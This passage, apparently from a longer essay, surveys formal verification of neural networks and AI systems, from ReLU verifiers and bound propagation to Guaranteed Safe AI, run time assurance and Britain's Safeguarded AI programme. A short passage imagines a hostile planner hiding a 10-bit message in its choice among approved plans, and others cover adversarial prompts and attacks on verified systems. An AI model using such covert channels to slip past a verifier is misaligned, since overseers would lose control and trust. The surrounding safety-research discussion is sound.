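Researchers can already prove such theorems for small neural networks. Like theorems about other programs, they have a precondition and a postcondition. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. A useful property might be that the network never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left.

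### Exact search

A ReLU outputs 0 when its input is negative and returns the input unchanged when it is positive. If we knew which case applied to each ReLU, the whole network would be linear, and a standard method could determine whether any permitted input breaks the property. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to avoid splitting most ReLUs into two cases. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the program lets a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily, then repairs the disagreement. It splits a ReLU only if the repairs fail. Early runs on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs have now settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions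 with a limit of 116 seconds each. The programs proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

Exact search probably can't be fast for every network, because a network can encode a famously hard problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to find values of true or false that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Nobody knows a method that is fast on every list, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. To encode a list, let each input be a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and give each clause a unit such as

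ReLU(C − A − B)

For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more units for each variable compute

ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1)

which is 0 only when A is exactly 0 or 1. The list has a solution if and only if some input makes all these quantities 0. A program that could quickly settle such questions for every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly too. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, because one only has to run the network on it. Problems that combine these two features are *NP-complete*.

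NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random lists of clauses with up to 100 variables, and four programs solved them all.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation is faster because it tracks a range for each number in the network instead of separate cases. For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, a hidden layer of two ReLUs, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y. The bounds in the third column come from arithmetic on the lowest and highest values in the rows above.

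| Quantity | Formula | Calculated bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sum | x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Second sum | x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| h₁ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| h₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| y | h₁ − h₂ | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

The bounds prove that y never exceeds 2 without testing any input. They are sound, since the true range always lies inside them. But they don't prove that y is never negative, although this is true. The lower bound of −1 combines h₁ = 0, which requires x₁ to be 0, with h₂ = 1, which requires x₁ to be 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, even though both depend on the same input.

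A method called CROWN keeps some of this information by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. When its input a lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(a) is at most (a + 1)/2, so

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2

This is never below −0.5, a tighter bound than −1. Splitting on h₂ then gives the exact answer. If x₁ is less than x₂, h₂ is 0 and y is x₁ + x₂. Otherwise y is 2x₂. Neither expression can be negative. The program that won the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting in this way and runs the calculations on a GPU.

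Interval bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from the overestimates of the one before. Suppose a layer turns u and v into u + v and u − v, plus constants large enough to keep every ReLU positive. Two such layers turn u and v into 2u and 2v plus constants, so the true ranges double. The calculated ranges double at each layer, so they quadruple. After 20 layers, the calculated ranges are 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times too wide. The bounds may be tighter or looser in real networks, which have other weights, but bounds this loose rarely prove anything useful.

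### What verifiers can handle now

Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Most of the questions about images concern *robustness*, which means that the network gives a picture the same label when each colour value changes by no more than a small amount. The table gives some results for α,β-CROWN.

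| Networks | Parameters | What the program had to settle | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Properties of turn advice | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness, with one or more pixels changed | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness | 123 of 200 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition. The program did worse on transformers about 2,000 times smaller, partly because the test's designers had removed the easy questions and partly because attention is hard to bound. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. If both equal some x between −1 and 1, their product is between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic, which treats them as independent, gives −1 to 1. The designers also had to simplify the transformers, which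 have only two or three layers and classify about 60 per cent of unchanged images correctly.

Researchers are trying to close the gap. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) derives tighter bounds for the softmax step of attention, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads verification across several GPUs. But Qwen3-235B, an open language model, is about 1,700 times the size of VGGNet16 and three million times the size of the transformers in the competition. It also runs once per token, so a tiny change that alters one output token changes the input to every later run.

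*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a larger network, the language model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It tries to certify that the predicted next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change by up to 0.002. With a safety factor of 1.5 in the bounds, the method certified 54 per cent of cases, but tests showed that some of the certificates were false. With a factor of 2, it certified 40 per cent, and the tests found no false certificates in 450 cases. This is evidence that a factor of 2 is enough, but it isn't a guarantee like the one for the adder, because the soundness of the bounds rests on tests.

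### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier can be wrong too. In the transformer test, a program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. The designers had removed nearly every image with a known counterexample, so even a program that always output "proved" might have scored 100 per cent. ACT also made ten errors on other tests, so its perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs were correct.

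One test contains counterexamples that its designers hid, and a program called NeuralSAT lost points for eight answers on it. Vibecheck, which came second overall, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check, as Lean's tactics do.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides part of what this would require. Normally, a developer exports a network to another file format, and the verifier analyses the exported copy. If the copy treats the edges of an image differently, the proof is about a different network. TorchLean defines the network once in Lean and uses that definition both to run the network and to check bounds calculated by an outside program such as CROWN. An error in the outside program can then make the check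 fail but can't lead to a false theorem.

TorchLean doesn't verify the fast GPU kernels, so its guarantees depend on those kernels being correct. Rounding can also undermine a guarantee, because most verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds at every step. George and colleagues cite 2020 work in which Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to break networks that had been certified as robust.

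### Why robustness has an exact definition and truth doesn't

For an image x₀ and a permitted change ε, robustness is the statement

for every x, if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, then label(x) = label(x₀)

This robustness property refers only to numbers and the network's own output. It doesn't depend on what the picture shows, which makes it easy to state but also weak, because a network can satisfy it while labeling a photograph of a cat "dog".

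The corresponding statement for truth would be "for every prompt, what the model writes is true". Proving it would require a formal definition of truth for every sentence the model could write, including sentences about events after its training. A database can supply such a definition for a narrow subject, but nobody has one for open conversation.

Even robustness is harder to define for text, because there is no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. Adding the word "not" is a small change that should alter the answer. The competition's safeNLP test therefore works on numbers instead of words. It starts with sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and adds rewordings with the same meaning. A separate network turns each version into 30 numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point. For each sentence, the test uses the smallest box that contains all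 of these points. The verifier had to determine whether a classifier with 4,000 parameters gives the right label everywhere in the box.

Of 1,080 boxes, 418 passed and 662 contained a counterexample. A counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any real sentence. The proof for a box that passed doesn't cover new rewordings that fall outside the box, and it assumes that the network that turned the sentences into numbers placed them sensibly.

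### Proofs from an understanding of the network

If researchers know how a network works, they may be able to prove some of its properties without checking every input. Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Because "largest" has an exact definition, they could prove correctness, not just robustness.

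For four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Running the network on all of them would give its exact accuracy. Now suppose the explanation is that attention picks out the largest number and a later step copies it. In a simplified version, each number has an attention score that doesn't depend on its position. A program can compare the scores of all 2,016 pairs of different numbers. If the larger number always scores at least 5 more than the smaller, then the largest number in any input gets at least

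1 / (1 + 3e⁻⁵) = 98 per cent

of the attention, because at most three others compete with it. A few thousand comparisons have settled a fact about 16.8 million inputs. The rest of the proof would have to show that 98 per cent is enough for the correct answer to win.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound is still true if the explanation is wrong, but it will be low. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave better bounds, so the bound also helps measure how good an explanation is.

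The main obstacle is small differences between the explanation and the real weights. If 1,000 numbers are each off by up to 0.01 in no particular pattern, the errors usually cancel enough to leave a total of about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 10. Gross and colleagues call these errors compounding structureless errors. Their networks have a single attention layer and lack the layers where Nikankin and colleagues found most of Llama 3's rules for arithmetic, so it's unclear whether the method could work for a language model.

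### Bounding off-topic answers

A company that runs a chatbot for tax questions might want a guarantee that the chatbot will never write bomb-making instructions, whatever the user types. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde et al., 2025) addresses this with a second, small language model trained only on text about the permitted subject. This guide model is not given the user's prompt.

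The chatbot writes an answer y to the prompt x, and the system compares the probability L(y|x) that the chatbot gave to this text with the guide's probability G(y). With N tokens in the answer and a chosen factor c, it releases the answer only if

L(y|x) ≤ cᴺ × G(y)

Otherwise the chatbot tries again, up to T times, and the system declines if every attempt fails. The user therefore receives y with probability at most T × cᴺ × G(y).

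For example, if a dangerous text has 50 tokens and the guide gives it a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰, then with c = 10 and five attempts, the chance of producing it is at most 5 × 10⁻⁷⁰. The bound holds for every prompt, including one designed to manipulate the chatbot, because the prompt doesn't affect the right-hand side.

However, this limits the probability of only one particular text, and the same instructions can be worded in many ways. If the guide gave all 50-token versions together a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the bound for the whole group would be above 1 and therefore useless. The method also requires the guide to give dangerous text a low probability, which the company can test only on examples. It doesn't prevent a false answer to a tax question, because that answer is on topic.

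### Bounding the chance of a bad reply

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely a model is to break a rule when it answers a given prompt. It explores the possible replies as a tree. It runs the model once to get the probabilities of all first tokens, then repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished reply by another token. A fixed test, which the researchers call an oracle, judges each complete reply.

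At any moment, the explored replies give exact bounds on the chance of an acceptable reply. Suppose the finished replies that pass have a total probability of 0.70, the ones that fail have 0.12, and 0.18 remains unexplored. The chance is then between 0.70 and 0.88. If a company requires at least 0.9, the program can already certify the prompt as risky. A prompt is safe once the lower bound reaches 0.9.

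The tests covered five open models, using prompts designed to provoke insecure code or toxic text. Each cell gives the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts out of 300.

| Model | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
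| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

These are by far the largest models in any of this work. The method can handle them because it uses only the token probabilities, not the network's internals. Each prompt takes about two minutes. Random sampling, with the same computing budget as the systematic search, certified only 34 of Llama's prompts as risky for toxic text.

The replies were at most 32 tokens long. The number of likely beginnings grows quickly with length, so the method can't handle a reply of several pages. The bounds also hold only for one prompt at a time, with fixed weights and a temperature of 1. To go beyond single prompts, the researchers randomly sampled a collection of adversarial prompts about private email addresses. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of that collection is risky for every one of the models. This statistical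 estimate doesn't apply to prompts outside the collection.

The certificates are only as reliable as the oracle. For toxic text, the oracle is Detoxify, a neural network classifier, with a cut-off of 0.5. BEAVER therefore bounds the chance that Detoxify will give a low score. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

### Rice's theorem

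Some people argue that verifying a language model is impossible in principle. One argument relies on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953: if a property concerns what programs do, and only some programs have it, then no program can determine for every program whether it has that property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever print an insult. Suppose one could. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P with its output hidden and then prints an insult. The new program prints the insult only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P.

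The theorem applies only to programs that might run forever. A language model with a limit on the length of prompts and replies always stops, and the number of possible prompts and replies is finite. Someone could in principle list them all, as with the eight cases of the adder. The list is computable, but far too long to make in practice. With a maximum reply length, BEAVER would also reach the exact probability if it ran for long enough.

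Rice's theorem also concerns a checker that has to handle every program and always answer yes or no. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving one particular program correct, as the developers of seL4 did, and it doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Interval arithmetic gave that answer when it failed to prove that y is never negative.

The theorem does matter for a model that can write and run programs, since those programs may run forever. It can also apply to the specification. Whether code is secure is undecidable in general, so BEAVER's oracle searches for a fixed list of insecure patterns instead.

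### Whether hallucination is inevitable for any computable model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any disagreement between a model and a computable function that gives the correct answer to every question. The paper proves that no model can learn every such function and concludes that all language models will hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the result holds regardless of architecture, training data or prompt.

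The core of the argument starts with a list of all the models, h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and a list of all the questions, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. For each question sᵢ, let the correct answer f(sᵢ) be one that none of the first i models gives. Then h₁ is wrong on every question, h₂ is wrong on every question from s₂ onwards, and every other model is wrong on infinitely many questions in the same way.

The proof is valid, but it defines the "truth" as a function constructed to contradict the models. The same argument applies to a pocket calculator, which gives wrong answers for a function f where 3 × (5 + 2) is 22. Nobody would call this a defect, because people want the calculator to compute arithmetic, not f. The theorem shows that every model fails on some function, which is much weaker than showing that every model fails on the questions people ask.

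Allowing a model to abstain also changes the result. In the theorem, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless f gives that answer. If "I don't know" is always acceptable, errors are no longer inevitable, as Kalai and colleagues show with the example of a program with a database. Even then, no program can answer every possible question correctly.

The theorem also assumes infinitely many possible questions. If questions have a maximum length, a large enough table could hold the correct answers to all of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the theorem, with a single standard of correctness on which every model fails infinitely often, but it also argues that such errors can be rare. If all of them were on prompts longer than a million words, for example, most users would never see one. Kalai and colleagues'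 statistical argument is more relevant to a real product, because it concerns how often a model will be wrong about facts that rarely appeared in its training data.

Xu and colleagues also point out that a model that can do only a limited amount of computing before it answers can't solve every problem that needs more. When it can't, it has to guess, abstain or pass the problem to another program.

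### Networks built to be verified

Developers can make a network easier to verify through *certified training*, which rewards it for tight bounds as well as correct labels. Ladner and colleagues include results for several networks trained this way. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small pictures, and the permitted change is a share of each colour value's full range.

| Pictures | Permitted change | Correct on unchanged pictures | Correct, with proof of robustness |
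|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly, so getting the proofs means giving up a lot of accuracy. The proofs also take a lot of computing. Even with 1,000 seconds for each picture, α,β-CROWN could not settle about 5 per cent of 60,000 questions about such networks.

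A system could run the verifier on each new picture and decline to answer if it found no proof. Its answers would then be robust, though some would still be wrong.

For text, developers can keep the verified part small by using verified classifiers as filters around a larger model, as the safeNLP team suggests. European law, for instance, requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when a user asks. A small classifier could recognise that question and trigger a reply the company wrote in advance, so the language model never answers it. The proof would only have to cover the classifier's 4,000 parameters, but the company would still have to trust the network that turns the question into numbers.

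## Guarantees for AI systems that act in the world

A filter can check a chatbot's reply from its text. But when an AI system drives a robot or controls a power grid, its output is a command, and what matters is the command's effect. The command "drive forward at 2 metres a second" is harmless in an empty aisle but dangerous if someone is standing there. A proof that it is safe therefore needs assumptions about the aisle, the brakes and the person.

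Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems around such proofs. Their framework has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. It may produce a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

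The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier has to approve its outputs before they take effect.

### A robot that must stop before it reaches a person

Suppose a learned planner drives a robot around a warehouse. The specification is that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. Proving this about the planner itself would be very hard, but a small braking program makes that unnecessary. The world model consists of four limits:

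- The robot's speed v is at most 2 metres a second.
- Its brakes reduce its speed by at least b = 2 metres a second every second.
- People move at a speed V of at most 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk.
- At most t = 0.25 seconds pass between the last distance check that the robot passes and the moment its brakes take hold.

In the worst case, the robot and the person head straight for each other. Before the brakes take hold, the gap between them shrinks by (v + V)t, or 0.9 metres. Braking then takes v/b, or 1 second. The robot's average speed during that second is v/2, so it travels v²/2b, or 1 metre, while the person covers Vv/b, or 1.6 metres. The robot may therefore keep driving only if the gap is greater than

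d = (v + V)t + v²/2b + Vv/b = 0.9 + 1 + 1.6 = 3.5 metres

The braking program measures the gap ten times a second. If the gap is more than 3.5 metres, the program lets the planner's command through. Otherwise it brakes until the robot stops. Like the proof for the invoice loop, this proof uses an invariant, which here is that the robot would stop in time if it started braking now. When the gap is above 3.5 metres, at least 2.6 metres remain by the time the brakes could take hold, and braking needs no more than that, so the invariant holds at every check. The proof covers every command the planner could give, even if the planner has been sabotaged, as long as it can't override the brakes or the speed limit.

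*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) uses the same two braking terms, v²/2b and Vv/b. The paper uses KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, to prove that its robot is safe on circular and spiral paths. The safety specification also applies only while the robot is moving, so a person could still walk into it after it stops. A stricter version requires the robot to leave the person enough room to stop too.

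### What the proof assumes

If one of the limits is wrong, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to that warehouse. The table shows how much room the robot would need in each case. The program would still let the robot drive at any distance above 3.5 metres.

| Limit in the proof | What might happen | Gap the robot would need |
|---|---|---|
| People move at 1.6 m/s or less | Someone runs at 3 m/s | 5.25 m |
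| Brakes take off at least 2 m/s each second | A wet floor halves the braking | 6.1 m |
| Brakes take hold within 0.25 s | The computer stalls for another half second | 5.3 m |
| The robot drives at 2 m/s or less | A faulty limiter allows 3 m/s | 5.8 m |

The sensor must also detect everyone within 3.5 metres. If a shelf could hide someone until they are 2 metres away, the robot has to slow down near that shelf. At about 1.2 metres a second, a gap of 2 metres is enough.

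Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking assumptions like these while the system is operating. Each time the robot stops, it could compare its actual braking with the assumed figure and drive more slowly if the brakes are weakening, but it can't check in advance that nobody will run.

The formula for errors over many steps, (1 − ε)ⁿ, also applies to the world model. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each of the robot's ten checks a second, the proof guarantees a 96 per cent chance of safety for an hour but only a 42 per cent chance for a day.

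### Run time assurance

Engineers used this arrangement, which they call *run time assurance*, before anyone proposed it for advanced AI. One common form is the Simplex architecture. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a Simplex system combines a complex, unverified controller with a verified backup controller, a monitor and a switch. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a switching rule in which the system predicts the next state under the main controller's command, uses that command if the state is safe, and otherwise uses the backup's. Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its backup.

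A system is safe only while its backup can still prevent an accident. A robot driving at full speed 1 metre from a person is already unsafe, even if it hasn't hit anyone, because braking may not stop it in time. In some designs, engineers prove beforehand that the backup works from every state in a certain region. In others, the system keeps calculating complete safe paths while running and can fall back on the latest one at any time.

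A safe backup isn't always easy to find. A warehouse robot can stop, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. A system can also be safe but useless. For example, the robot might brake so often in a busy aisle that it never delivers anything. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such filters deal with dangers like collisions, and adds a check that a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission within its remaining budget.

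### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts of their framework on its own scale, by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales are independent, so a row of this table doesn't describe a single system.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No measured assurance |
| 1 | Learned simulator that nobody can interpret | Judgements by a group of people | Improvised tests |
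| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests with random variation |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow from physical laws | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for failures |
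| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Written by AI in parts that people audit | Search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what is still unchecked |
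| 9 | | | Proven upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof that people can read |

Only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier give strong guarantees. The warehouse robot reaches level 10 because its proof fits in a paragraph, but its specification is only at level 3. The specification covers contact with a moving robot but not, for example, a box falling off the robot onto someone's foot.

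### Proof as a condition for acting

Tegmark and Omohundro, who both contributed to that framework, had made a stronger claim a year earlier in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argue that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, because even a system far more intelligent than people can't prove a falsehood, and a cheap, simple machine can check its proofs.

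Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce safety requirements by checking proofs. A graphics processor would run only programs that carry a proof of compliance with its rules, a drone would fly only with a proof of safety, and a machine that makes DNA would also require a proof before operating. To release an engineered virus, a terrorist group would have to get past the checks on all of these machines. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs with proofs to generally be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover methods, and other AI tools would convert those methods into code.

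The argument about checking is sound, although the false Collatz proof shows that real checkers can have bugs. But even a correctly checked proof guarantees only that the system follows the formal rules. Tegmark and Omohundro say that people who want an AI that never lies should refuse to run any version without a proof that it never does. Such a proof would need a formal definition of lying, which is much harder to write than a rule about braking.

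### Whether anyone can model people and biology

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had verified properties of its software, but nobody had a proof that it would land safely. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

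He considers the most serious threats too complex to model at all. He argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to someone, a computer would have to simulate the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need to start from the body's actual state, but mapping one-millionth of a brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

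Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be correct without being precise. The model can use a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything that could happen and usually for more. The robot's proof, for example, covers every path a person could take at up to 1.6 metres a second, so it doesn't need to predict where anyone will walk or model anyone's brain. The drawback is that the robot also brakes for people who were about to turn away.

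Ammann suggests a similar shortcut for viruses. A program would check whether a virus could enter human cells by comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the cells' surface, without simulating a body. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that a full defence of this kind is beyond current capabilities. The test would cover only one route to harm, and Dickson mentions another, inserting DNA directly into a cell.

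A reader of Dickson's article objects that he attacks a broader claim than the one in the framework, which refers to DNA machines that can't make *certain* pathogens. Proving that a machine rejects every sequence on a list is ordinary software verification. The difficult part is then establishing that the list is complete, which can't be done with a proof about the machine.

Dickson also says that engineers can produce only estimates for physical systems, not guarantees. Ammann calls this a false choice, because a proof can establish, for instance, that the probability of overheating is at most 1 per cent. Such a bound is a guarantee in the strict sense, but it depends on the world model. If the model's probabilities come from past measurements, the bound can fail when conditions change.

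The replies are weakest where an AI system's effects depend on what people believe. There is no obvious upper limit on how a sentence might influence someone, as there is on how fast a person can walk. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of Ammann's article asks how anyone could overapproximate human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" has disputed edge cases, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, and recommends it for subjects that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

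### Attackers and substituted machines

The 1.6-metre limit is reasonable if people in the warehouse are not trying to cause an accident. An attacker can deliberately break the limit, cover the sensor or oil the floor. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Even people without bad intentions may change their behaviour, for example by driving more aggressively around automated cars once they know the cars give way.

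Designers can extend a system's world model to include some attacks, but each addition makes the system more cautious. If the robot had to allow for sprinters at 8 metres a second, it would need a gap of 11.5 metres. It would also need a defence, such as a second sensor of a different type, against attacks on the sensor itself.

The planner might be hostile. If 1,024 different plans all satisfy the specification, it could pass a hidden 10-bit message by choosing among them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the accepted solution is the only one, so that the system can only give it or decline. This would work for a problem with a single best answer, but most practical tasks have many acceptable ones. She also suggests a weaker rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

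Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them, which might have a hidden defect or a back door. Ammann proposes cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. These could show that a machine contains the approved program, but someone would still have to inspect its physical parts, such as the brakes.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

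The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, is spending £59 million on a programme to develop these ideas, initially under Dalrymple. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine British teams would work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

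The plan has since changed twice. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI models and moved its £18 million to software tools. According to Dalrymple in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects continue. One reason given in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect against openly available models because people can use them without it.

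Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes its new aims in a programme thesis (2026), also called *Safeguarded AI*. The main product will be an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write models and proofs in parallel while people audit the specifications. The toolkit should also handle *certificates*, which are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose someone wants to prove that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. A second network could learn a quantity that falls at every step until the grid settles, much as n − i fell on every pass through the invoice loop. A small program would then only have to confirm that the quantity always falls.

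The first applications are in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. They include work on containing AI agents and protecting code in Android devices. An earlier American military programme, HACMS, provides good evidence that this kind of verification can work. Verified components such as the seL4 microkernel withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter.

ARIA reports less progress on physical systems. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA's programme page doesn't describe any deployed AI system with a proven limit on its physical effects. The programme ends in late 2027, and physical systems remain among its later goals. Its change of direction postpones the experiments that would test Dickson's objections. The change doesn't show that he was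 right, because ARIA attributes it to the speed of AI progress and not to any failure of its physical models.

### Replacing the language model as the planner

Run time assurance limits what an unpredictable planner can do. Some researchers want to replace the language model with a planner whose decisions are easier to predict.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposes *objective-driven* systems. Such a system has a learned world model f, which predicts the state s that each action a will lead to. It searches for the series of actions with the lowest total cost C:

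choose a₁, …, aₙ to minimise C(s₁) + … + C(sₙ), where sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

The cost can include guardrails, such as a very high penalty for driving close to a person. If the search works properly, people know in advance which predicted outcomes the system will avoid. Whether the actual outcomes match the predictions depends on f, and searching can make f's errors matter more. Suppose the robot compares 1,000 plans, and f wrongly predicts that 10 dangerous ones are safe. If those 10 are the fastest because they cut across a walkway, the robot will choose one of them, even though f is right about 99 per cent of the plans. In 2025, Meta reported that robot arms planning with its V-JEPA 2 world model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. This shows that the method can work on real machines, but not that its guardrails are reliable.

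Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, proposes *Scientist AI*, which would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another system's action will cause harm. It would average over every theory T that might explain the data D:

P(harm) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | action, T)

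An AI system driving down an aisle might assign a probability of 0.9 to a shape ahead being a stack of boxes and 0.1 to it being a crouching person. If driving on would injure a person 30 per cent of the time, the probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent. A system that acted on the most likely explanation would drive on, but one that limited the probability of harm to 1 per cent would stop. Calculating these probabilities exactly usually takes too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues describe neural networks that approximate them and should become more accurate with more training. But after any finite amount of training, the network may still underestimate the probability of harm, so its estimate isn't a proven limit.

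*Energy-based* reasoning models give a whole proposed answer a score, called its energy, instead of choosing one token after another. Low energy means the answer fits the question, and the system adjusts the answer to reduce its energy. Logical Intelligence, the company that makes the Aleph prover, has demonstrated its energy-based model, Kona, on Sudoku puzzles. A programmer could write an exact energy function for Sudoku by counting the repeated digits in each row, column and box. A completed grid that keeps the given digits and has zero energy is then guaranteed to be correct. A learned energy function can't guarantee this, because it may give a wrong answer the lowest score. The guarantee comes from the puzzle's exact rules, and a short program can check a language model's solution against them just as well.
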